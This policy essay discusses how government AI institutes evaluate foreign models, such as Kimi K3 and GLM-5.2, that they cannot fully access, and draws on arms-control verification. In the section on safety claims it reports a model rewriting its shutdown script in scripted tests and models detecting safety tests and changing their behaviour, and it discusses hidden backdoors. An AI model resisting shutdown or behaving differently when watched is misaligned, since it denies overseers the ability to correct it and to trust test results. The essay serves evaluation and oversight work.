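# How public institutes should evaluate foreign AI models they cannot fully access

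## Who tests foreign AI models, and what access they lack

Several governments run institutes that measure what AI models can do and how easily people can misuse them. When a developer cooperates, the institute may get early access, technical advice and a version with some filters switched off. It often gets none of these for a foreign model, so it tests whatever the company has released to the public, sometimes within days, and must then judge what conclusions the results can support.

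The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint finding that K3 was well below the leading American models in its ability to carry out cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The two institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of the way the model was hosted.

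### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter it. CAISI, the American institute, tested one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, by downloading the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It could not do that with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model that outsiders can reach only through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model on someone else's machines. Open-weight models usually have an API too, but CAISI warns that tests through it may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Kimi K3 was due to be open-weight, but its weights were not published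 for the first eleven days after its release.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. ExploitBench contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores a model by how far it gets from crashing the program towards running code of its own choosing. Anyone can read a public benchmark, so its tasks may be in a model's training data. Evaluators therefore also use held-out (unpublished) benchmarks, such as CAISI's PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software benchmark of its own.

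On its own, a language model only produces text. To repair a program or attack a network, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. A badly fitted scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is. Japan's AI Safety Institute first measured Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, at 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, below its predecessor. According to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the logs showed that the score was low because on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that grades submissions. The institute changed three settings for handling the model's reasoning, and the average score rose to 8.34.

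The token budget, which caps how many tokens (word fragments) a model may process in one attempt, also limits its score. UK AISI and CAISI allowed 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated computer network) in which the model must complete a multi-step attack. A model that needed 150 million would have counted as failing. UK AISI has found that raising such caps changes the capability it measures.

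Safeguards come in two kinds. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the weights. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve similar work without the stated bad intent. System-level safeguards operate outside the weights. For example, a provider might run a second program that reads each conversation and ends it if it turns to biological weapons. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without the provider's filters and can also remove the trained refusals.

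### The institutes and their mandates

The American institute has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current name appears on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The wording matches an executive order that directs the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The institute's evaluations of foreign models published through September 2026 all carry the name CAISI.

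CAISI has unusually explicit instructions on foreign models. America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 programme, directs it to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI noted this when it released the first evaluation. Its current mandate covers the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign ones, the state of international competition, and security flaws, including possible backdoors.

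UK AISI is part of the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Most of the leading models it tests are foreign, and most of those are American. It can draw on what it calls voluntary collaborations with two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer's willingness to help therefore matters more to an evaluator than the model's nationality, and a British team may know far more about a Californian model than about one from Beijing.

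Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, and tests Chinese and American models side by side. South Korea opened its institute in 2024 inside a state electronics research institute, and Singapore's is at Nanyang Technological University. Australia's AI Safety Institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and work on evaluation methods with UK AISI. The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is a regulator as well as a tester. It supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, wherever they are based.

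Chinese authorities are building their own capacity to test AI models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported a state-led effort to create a general benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false statements. However, no Chinese state evaluation of a specific American model, comparable to CAISI's reports on DeepSeek or Kimi, appears to be public.

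### Published evaluations, September 2025 to October 2026

- 30 September 2025: CAISI on DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, alongside four American models.
- 12 December 2025: CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November.
- 1 May 2026: CAISI (2026) on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April.
- July 2026: UK AISI on GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models, cyber capabilities only.
- 17 July 2026: CAISI (2026) on GLM-5.2, in a report dated 8 July.
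- 23 July 2026: UK AISI / CAISI on Kimi K3, cyber capabilities only.
- 17 September 2026: CAISI on GLM-5.3, cyber capabilities only, a date given by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.
- 2 October 2026: Japan's AI Safety Institute on GLM-5.2, alongside two Anthropic models, as 日本時事新聞 reported.
- 30 October 2026: Japan's AI Safety Institute on GLM-5.3, also in 日本時事新聞.

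CAISI published its finding on Kimi K3 seven days after the model's release, compared with 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking, 31 for GLM-5.2 and 34 for GLM-5.3. The K3 finding covered only one domain.

### An evaluation with the weights in hand: Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking is a useful baseline because the most important kind of access, access to the model's weights, was available to anyone. Moonshot released the model with open weights on 6 November 2025. CAISI ran eight capability benchmarks using the methods from its DeepSeek report, and compared the results with those of three DeepSeek models, two closed American models, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on six of the eight benchmarks.

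| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
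| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

CAISI concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release, that it still trailed the leading American models, and that it was "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The first two conclusions broadly fit the scores, although Kimi came top on SMT 2025. The third fits less evenly, because Kimi scored nearly 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench but no higher on Cybench, so "modest" describes an average of two quite different results. CAISI also said Kimi improved on earlier open-weight models, yet gpt-oss beat it by 9.5 points on Cybench. The published table has no margins of error, so readers cannot tell whether a gap of that size could be due to chance.

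CAISI also asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages. Its answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese, 7% in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the effect. CAISI also found that a month after release, the model had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. The download count is weak evidence of how much people use the model through Moonshot's own service.

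### What can be missing

The most obvious gap in access is the weights. This gap is permanent for a closed model and was due to last eleven days for Kimi K3. Even an institute that has the weights may be unable to run them. Moonshot AI's technical summary, *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so an institute would need ten of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold them. Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, reduces the memory needed but sometimes worsens performance. An institute without a large cluster may therefore depend on a commercial host even for a model that is free to download.

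Institutes have little time to test a model before it goes out of date. Japan's institute reported on 2 October that advanced attack capability had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Four weeks later, the institute tested GLM-5.3 and found that it outscored Opus 4.8, so the earlier conclusion no longer described the models in circulation.

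Many Chinese models have little published documentation. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases from nine Chinese companies. Researchers could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of the releases, and nine had such a result by launch. The companies may have run tests privately, but outside evaluators can't check their own results against unpublished ones. CAISI had Z.ai's science and mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 and reproduced two of them to confirm that its copy of the model was working properly. Z.ai had reported no scores for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. Developers' instructions can also affect results. CAISI found that the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

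The developer's help is hardest to replace when safeguards interfere with a capability test. CAISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the system-level safeguards off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. Without the developer's help, an outside evaluator cannot get a closed model's safeguards turned off, so it may not know whether a task failed because the model lacked the ability or because a filter stopped it. This problem did not arise with Kimi K3, because the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

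An institute may lack permission to test a model even when it has the technical means. An API's terms of use may exclude customers in some countries or forbid writing attack code, which is what a cyber evaluation asks a model to do. An institute that downloads the weights instead avoids the API's terms, but it must still comply with the model's licence and the law of its own country.

### The decisions that draw on the findings

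One use of evaluations is to inform government purchases. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support evaluation when federal agencies acquire AI through a platform called USAi. Besides how capable a model is, a buyer needs to know, for example, whether it leaks data or follows malicious instructions hidden in an email.

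Governments may also use findings to justify restrictions. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to national security. Its proposals include publishing a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major release, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The quickest evaluation so far took more than twice that long and did not cover most of the subject.

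Cyber defenders need more specific information than a ranking. The same think tank wants the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to send out alerts about new models. Japan's institute has sketched how a company might use evaluation results to decide which software flaws to fix first. When a model newly succeeds against a known vulnerability, the security team would check the logs to see which weakness the attack code actually used. It would then check whether the company runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it, and whether the fix is already in place. The institute has not tested whether this improves on existing rankings. It also cautions that a low score alone is no reason to postpone a fix, because attackers can give an open-weight model better tools and more attempts than an evaluator did.

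## Deciding what the available access can answer

Before running any tests, an institute should check whether the access it has is enough to answer its question. A purchasing department needs to know how a model behaves in the form it would buy, while a cyber defence agency needs to know what an attacker could do with a private copy, and these questions require different kinds of access.

### Access to the model, information and time

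*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The paper grades access to the model by how much of its internals an evaluator can reach. With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. It can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change everything in the model, including activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

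Evaluators benefit from knowing what the developer trained the model on, how it configures the public service, what its own tests found and how its safeguards work. Evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. UK AISI and CAISI published their finding on Kimi K3 five working days after its release.

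Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels, from AL1 to AL3. They wrote the scale for companies that choose to give evaluators access, and it fits foreign models badly. Even AL1, the lowest level, includes a version of the model without refusal training, a way to switch off the filters, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and 20 working days for the evaluation. An ordinary customer of a public API gets almost none of this. An institute that downloads open weights has the model access of AL3, the highest level, but may know less about the model's training than AL1 requires.

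For foreign models, six levels are more practical:

1. **Documents only:** the developer's publications and other people's test results.
2. **The developer's public API**, on the same terms as any customer.
3. **A third-party host**, meaning a cloud company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model.
4. **Downloaded weights**, which the institute runs on computers it controls.
5. **Weights plus fine-tuning**, which takes more computing power and specialist staff.
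6. **Full cooperation**, in which the developer supplies documentation, staff to answer questions and a version with the filters off.

Each kind of access on this list generally gives an institute more control over the model than the one before it, but not more knowledge of the public service. A team with the weights on its own machines may know nothing about the filters the developer's customers encounter, so it may need the API as well.

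### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

A model can do something if there is at least one way to get it to do so. One success is enough to show this, provided that the evaluator ran the right model, the task required the skill, the answer was not available to copy, and the scoring was correct.

In the Kimi K3 evaluation, for example, UK AISI and CAISI gave the model ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The leading American models got to step 28.5 on average, and K3 to step 17. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. K3's single success shows that it can carry out this attack on a weakly defended network within the token budget it was given,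 but not that it could break into a well-defended company.

Saying that a model "cannot" do a task is a much stronger claim. It means that no prompt, tool, budget or extra training within a realistic user's reach would produce a success, and an evaluator can try only a few of these. K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 of them on average. This is good evidence that K3 was weaker under those conditions, but it does not show that K3 cannot do the tasks.

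One reason for caution is that a model capable of a task can still fail every attempt by chance. If K3's true success rate on the network attack was 10%, the institutes had about a 35% chance of seeing no success in ten attempts (0.9^10). More attempts reduce this problem, but they don't correct a bad setup. Japan's institute ran GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks and still got a misleadingly low score until it changed three settings.

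Before claiming that a model cannot do something, an institute needs to test the skill broadly and use strong elicitation, meaning a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance. The effort should match what real users could do. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so an institute should try fine-tuning it before saying it cannot help with an attack. For a closed service that offers no fine-tuning, the institute could make a narrower claim about what customers can get from it. An institute that can't make that effort can still report that the model did not succeed in a stated number of attempts, with stated tools and budget.

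### Claims about safety, services and hidden behaviour

A claim that one model is safer than another has to specify the form in which people will use them. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek commissioned, included tests of whether the model would interfere with a script meant to shut it down. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite the script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. If a rival model did this in 25% of tests in either form, DeepSeek's model would be safer as a hosted service but less safe as a download. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, adds that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests and not in live use, so neither percentage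 measures how often it would happen with ordinary customers.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also distort safety comparisons. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models could detect safety tests and change their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of evaluation awareness. A model that recognises tests more often than another may look safer without being safer in use.

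An institute has to test a service itself to find out how it behaves, and the results can go out of date quickly because the provider can change the model, the filters or the instructions without telling anyone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a correct finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it when those conditions change. For a public API, these would include the dates of testing, the name of the model version, and the country and type of account.

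The hardest claim to support is that a model contains no hidden behaviour. The usual worry is a backdoor, a response that the model gives only when its input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of four tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and trying a million per second would take about three million years. Charnock and colleagues judge backdoors very hard to detect with black-box access, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. White-box methods make the search easier because an evaluator can look for suspicious patterns inside the model, but a failed search doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor. An institute such as CAISI can therefore report which methods it used and that it found no backdoor, but not that a model is free of them.

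The table applies these points to the six levels.

| Access | Claims it supports | Claims it cannot support | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | What the developer or another tester reports | Any of the five claims as the institute's own finding | Missing or selective reporting |
| Developer's public API | "Can do X"; "the service in use behaves thus", for the dates tested; "is safer than Y", between services on the requests tested | "Cannot do X"; "contains no hidden behaviour"; how the model behaves without filters | Filters, usage limits and unannounced changes |
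| Third-party host | "Can do X"; how that host's service behaves | "Cannot do X"; "contains no hidden behaviour"; how the developer's own service behaves | The host may have altered or misconfigured its copy |
| Downloaded weights | "Can do X"; "is safer than Y", between models as downloaded, for the behaviour tested | "The service in use behaves thus"; "contains no hidden behaviour"; "cannot do X", except as a provisional finding | A poor setup that hides ability |
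| Weights plus fine-tuning | "Can do X after this training"; "cannot do X", within stated limits; how easily users can remove refusals | "The service in use behaves thus"; "contains no hidden behaviour" | Training that is too weak to reveal a skill, or that teaches a new one |
| Full cooperation | "Can do X"; "cannot do X", within stated limits; "is safer than Y"; "the service in use behaves thus" | "Contains no hidden behaviour" | Reliance on what the developer chooses to show |

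If an institute can use a model only through an API, filters may hide the model's ability, and usage limits may prevent the institute from running enough tests for a reliable average. Access to the weights helps with both problems. It also lets an evaluator read the probabilities behind each answer, which can give a more precise estimate from fewer runs. Needing fewer runs partly makes up for a short deadline.

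### Documents as evidence

In the first days after a release, an institute sometimes has only documents to work from, and Chinese developers have published few that would help. The SemiAnalysis review covered 857 Chinese releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 and matched a published safety result to only 31 of them. China Economic Review reported that the researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The other 13 apparently had some disclosure, but no result that the researchers could tie to the model.

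Given this count, an institute should not expect to find a usable safety result for a new Chinese model. The count is weaker evidence of how cautious the companies are. It covers every release over more than five years, probably including many small models that no government would test, so the share for recent leading models could be higher. It also covers only Chinese companies, so it can't show that they publish less than American or European ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies on their safety practices, gave failing grades to three: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France.

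CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Its tests have identified serious risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported. A foreign institute can learn from these results which risks to look for, but usually not which models have them.

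Who controlled the test also affects how much an institute should trust a document. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's assessment, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, agreed its fee in advance, and gave DeepSeek no chance to review, revise or veto the findings. It also published a result that DeepSeek had no commercial reason to want. An institute could reasonably treat the 40% figure as a strong lead and repeat the test on the downloadable weights. A reassuring figure from a developer's own launch announcement deserves less trust, because the company chose which tests to report.

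### Who can compel access

The EU has the clearest legal powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and any further information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline. The EU AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission makes the request.

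Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult the board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

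The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained these enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No evaluation under Article 92 appears to be public yet, so it is unclear how much access the AI Office will obtain in practice.

The Act applies to foreign companies, including Chinese ones, that place models on the EU market. A company with European customers has more to lose by not cooperating than one that only publishes weights. Even if the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model whose weights were public, copies people had already downloaded would remain in use. The Code of Practice goes further than the Act on access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring signatories to give these evaluators the model versions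 with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning, for monitoring after release. But signing is voluntary, and none of the large Chinese developers was among the first signatories in August 2025.

The American and British institutes rely mainly on agreements with developers. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that covered access to major models before and after release, and UK AISI has its own voluntary arrangements. Such agreements can provide a great deal of access. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of the design and known weaknesses. But the developer still decides how much to provide and for how long. Woodward and Rogoyski write that an American executive order of June 2026 set up a standing process for the government to review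 leading models before release. That may strengthen CAISI's position with American companies, but it doesn't give CAISI or UK AISI a way to make Moonshot or Z.ai open its records.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given some private evaluators much deeper access than a foreign institute can expect. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. It compared these staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

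OpenAI spread its access across more organisations than Anthropic, whose arrangement gives one group a wide view of the company. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. This arrangement allows for more varied expertise, but an assessor may not be free to follow a problem beyond its agreed scope.

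In both cases the company chose the evaluators. A government institute in another country gets the published report, which it should treat as a document, though one from a better-informed source than most. Even these evaluators can't rule out everything. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and an auditor could exclude significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

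### When a government can withdraw access

For most countries, the leading closed models are American. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign from American users quickly enough, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable, the more widely used one, returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails.

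An institute outside the United States that was comparing Fable with a Chinese model in mid-June would have lost access to Fable for 19 days. Its Fable scores from before and after the interruption might not have been comparable, because the guardrails had changed. A British or Japanese institute can lose access through a decision that neither it nor the American developer made, even if the two have a good relationship.

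Open weights offer some protection, since no one can switch off a copy that an institute already holds. But China could restrict its companies' future releases, and the companies may choose to hold back models. DeepSeek's new risk policy, published on 3 December 2026, treats the hosted service and the weights as separate releases, each with its own risk assessment (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek will release the weights of a model that matches the leading closed ones only if its assessment shows an adequate margin of safety. If it withholds them, foreign institutes will have to test that model through an API, as they do with American ones.

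Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access. For evaluators, such a guarantee should cover testing as well as ordinary use and require notice before a model is changed or withdrawn. Without such a guarantee, an institute can still save the full logs of every test, record the exact model version and date, and keep a downloaded open-weight model for comparison. If a closed model becomes unavailable, the institute will still have its earlier results and can run new tests on the open-weight model.

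## Setting the standard of proof: how arms inspectors decide how much checking is enough

Officials could draw opposite conclusions from Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at the simulated network attack. An official already worried about Chinese models could take it as proof that a downloadable model can break into a company's network, while one opposed to restrictions could point to the nine failures. The score can't settle their disagreement, which is about how much ability is too much. An institute can avoid much of this argument if, before the first run, it and the people who will use the result agree on what score would lead them to act.

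Arms inspectors can't check everything, so they have long set their standard of proof in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, sets its acceptable rate of false alarms before it runs its statistical tests. It must also decide how large a loss matters and what chance of missing it is tolerable before it can work out how many items to measure.

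### Adequate and effective verification

In June 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The US Senate then had to consider whether American intelligence could catch Soviet cheating. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* quoted Defense Secretary Harold Brown as confident that the United States would detect any "significant violation", though he did not promise to catch every breach. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University explained the reasoning in *SALT II* (1979), a Mershon Center paper for a mock Senate hearing. They called verification adequate if it made "the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation".

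This standard depends on time as well as size. The United States had just lost two listening posts in Iran that monitored Soviet missile tests. The New York Times reported Brown's estimate that regaining the ability "to verify adequately" would take about a year, while the Soviet Union would need a "period of years" to carry out a violation. If both estimates were right, the gap in monitoring was tolerable. Senator John Glenn still said he would oppose the treaty unless someone convinced him that the United States could verify it.

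Milburn and Watman also estimated the chance that a new Soviet weapon would escape notice through all four required stages: development, testing, production and deployment. They calculated that even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, it would miss all four only about 6% of the time (0.5^4). This assumes that the four chances are independent, but a country that can hide its tests may also be good at hiding its factories. An AI institute would make the same mistake if it ran four cyber benchmarks on one badly fitted scaffold and counted them as four independent chances to notice a skill.

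The Reagan administration wanted a stricter test, which it called "effective" verification. Many conservatives thought the old standard had failed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that the Soviet Union had gone on violating its agreements, often in militarily significant ways, and gave the SS-25 missile as an example. But the definition the administration used to defend its own treaty was close to the earlier one. The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. A week after the signing, Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, explained the standard in a speech preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said the United States wanted to be sure that the Soviet Union had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and to detect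 any such violation in time to respond.

Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, could possibly rule that out, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on American soil. But the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being seen, so it could hide a few missiles but not a militarily significant force.

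The INF Treaty changed the means of checking more than the standard of proof. American inspectors could count missiles, watch their destruction, return to former bases at short notice and monitor a factory that had assembled them. Before the treaty, *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm arms and disarmament institute SIPRI, had called the distinction between "adequate" and "effective" verification little more than semantic.

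SIPRI also explained why experts cannot calculate the right threshold. Seismologists can estimate the chance that a network of instruments will detect an underground nuclear test of a given size, but they cannot say whether that chance should be 90% to reassure the country doing the monitoring, or whether 30% would be enough to deter cheating. The answer depends on how much the two sides distrust each other and how much a country could gain from a successful violation.

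A proposed ban on making nuclear explosive material shows how hard it can be to defend a standard of proof in public. Its supporters would have accepted a monitoring system that could miss secret production equal to as much as 1% of the American stockpile each year. SIPRI considered this reasonable in military terms, since so small a change would hardly upset the balance between the two countries. But 1% of the stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons, and Brown observed that a president who called such a system adequate would probably end up on the front page of The New York Times.

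An AI institute's threshold is also partly a political choice. The institute can explain the consequences of each option, but the minister or agency that must act on the result should choose, preferably before anyone knows which company's model will cross the threshold. They should also agree on how to respond when a model does, because a warning is of little use if no one has decided what to do about it. A critic of SALT II complained in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* that the Carter administration had ignored the problems of defining a violation and enforcing compliance.

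### National technical means and managed access

Before the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on "national technical means", a country's own tools for watching another from outside. These included satellites with ordinary and infrared cameras, radar, and antennas that picked up telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. According to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, the term first appeared in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and no treaty that used it defined it. The United States did not want to list its secret methods, and a partial list might have left the methods it omitted without legal protection.

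Under the treaties, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of monitoring or impede them through deliberate concealment. This promise was hard to apply to telemetry. SALT II allowed a country to encrypt its telemetry unless this impeded verification of the treaty, and the two sides disagreed about when it did. Testing a closed model through its public API is a similar kind of outside observation, but no agreement forbids the developer from blocking a heavy user or ceasing to return token probabilities.

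Under managed access, the host of an on-site inspection may protect commercial secrets, or information that would help others build weapons, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The IAEA (2022) describes how this works at plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, whose design is sensitive. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times, to look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. These checks can show whether the plant is enriching uranium beyond the declared level without revealing how the centrifuges work.

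A developer could offer something similar by running an institute's held-out test on the developer's own computers, with the institute's staff present. The staff would see the answers and the logs but would not take away the weights. They would need a way to confirm that the tested model was the one the public uses, and a way to keep the developer from training on the test afterwards.

### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

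A country under full IAEA safeguards declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by measuring a sample of the items. They plan the work around three quantities:

- **Significant quantity:** the approximate amount of material for which the IAEA can't exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium.
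- **Timeliness goal:** how soon inspectors must detect a loss for the warning to be useful. This normally follows the time a country would need to turn the material into bomb components, which is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.
- **Detection probability:** the chance that inspectors notice if a significant quantity is missing. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training course at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium and 50% for less dangerous material.

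Physics and engineering inform the first two numbers, but the third is a judgement about how much risk to accept. An advisory group proposed numerical goals to the IAEA in 1977 and called them provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

Suppose a store holds N items and a cheat has emptied d of them, the smallest number that would add up to a significant quantity. If inspectors measure n items at random, each emptied item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d escape is then about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of missing them all, and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

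n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

If 5 of 100 items have been emptied and inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all five, n is 36.9, so they measure 37. If even one emptied item mattered, they would have to measure 90 to keep the same 10% chance. If they accepted a 50% chance of missing all five, they would need to measure only 13. The number of items to measure therefore depends heavily on how large a loss matters and what chance of missing it inspectors will accept.

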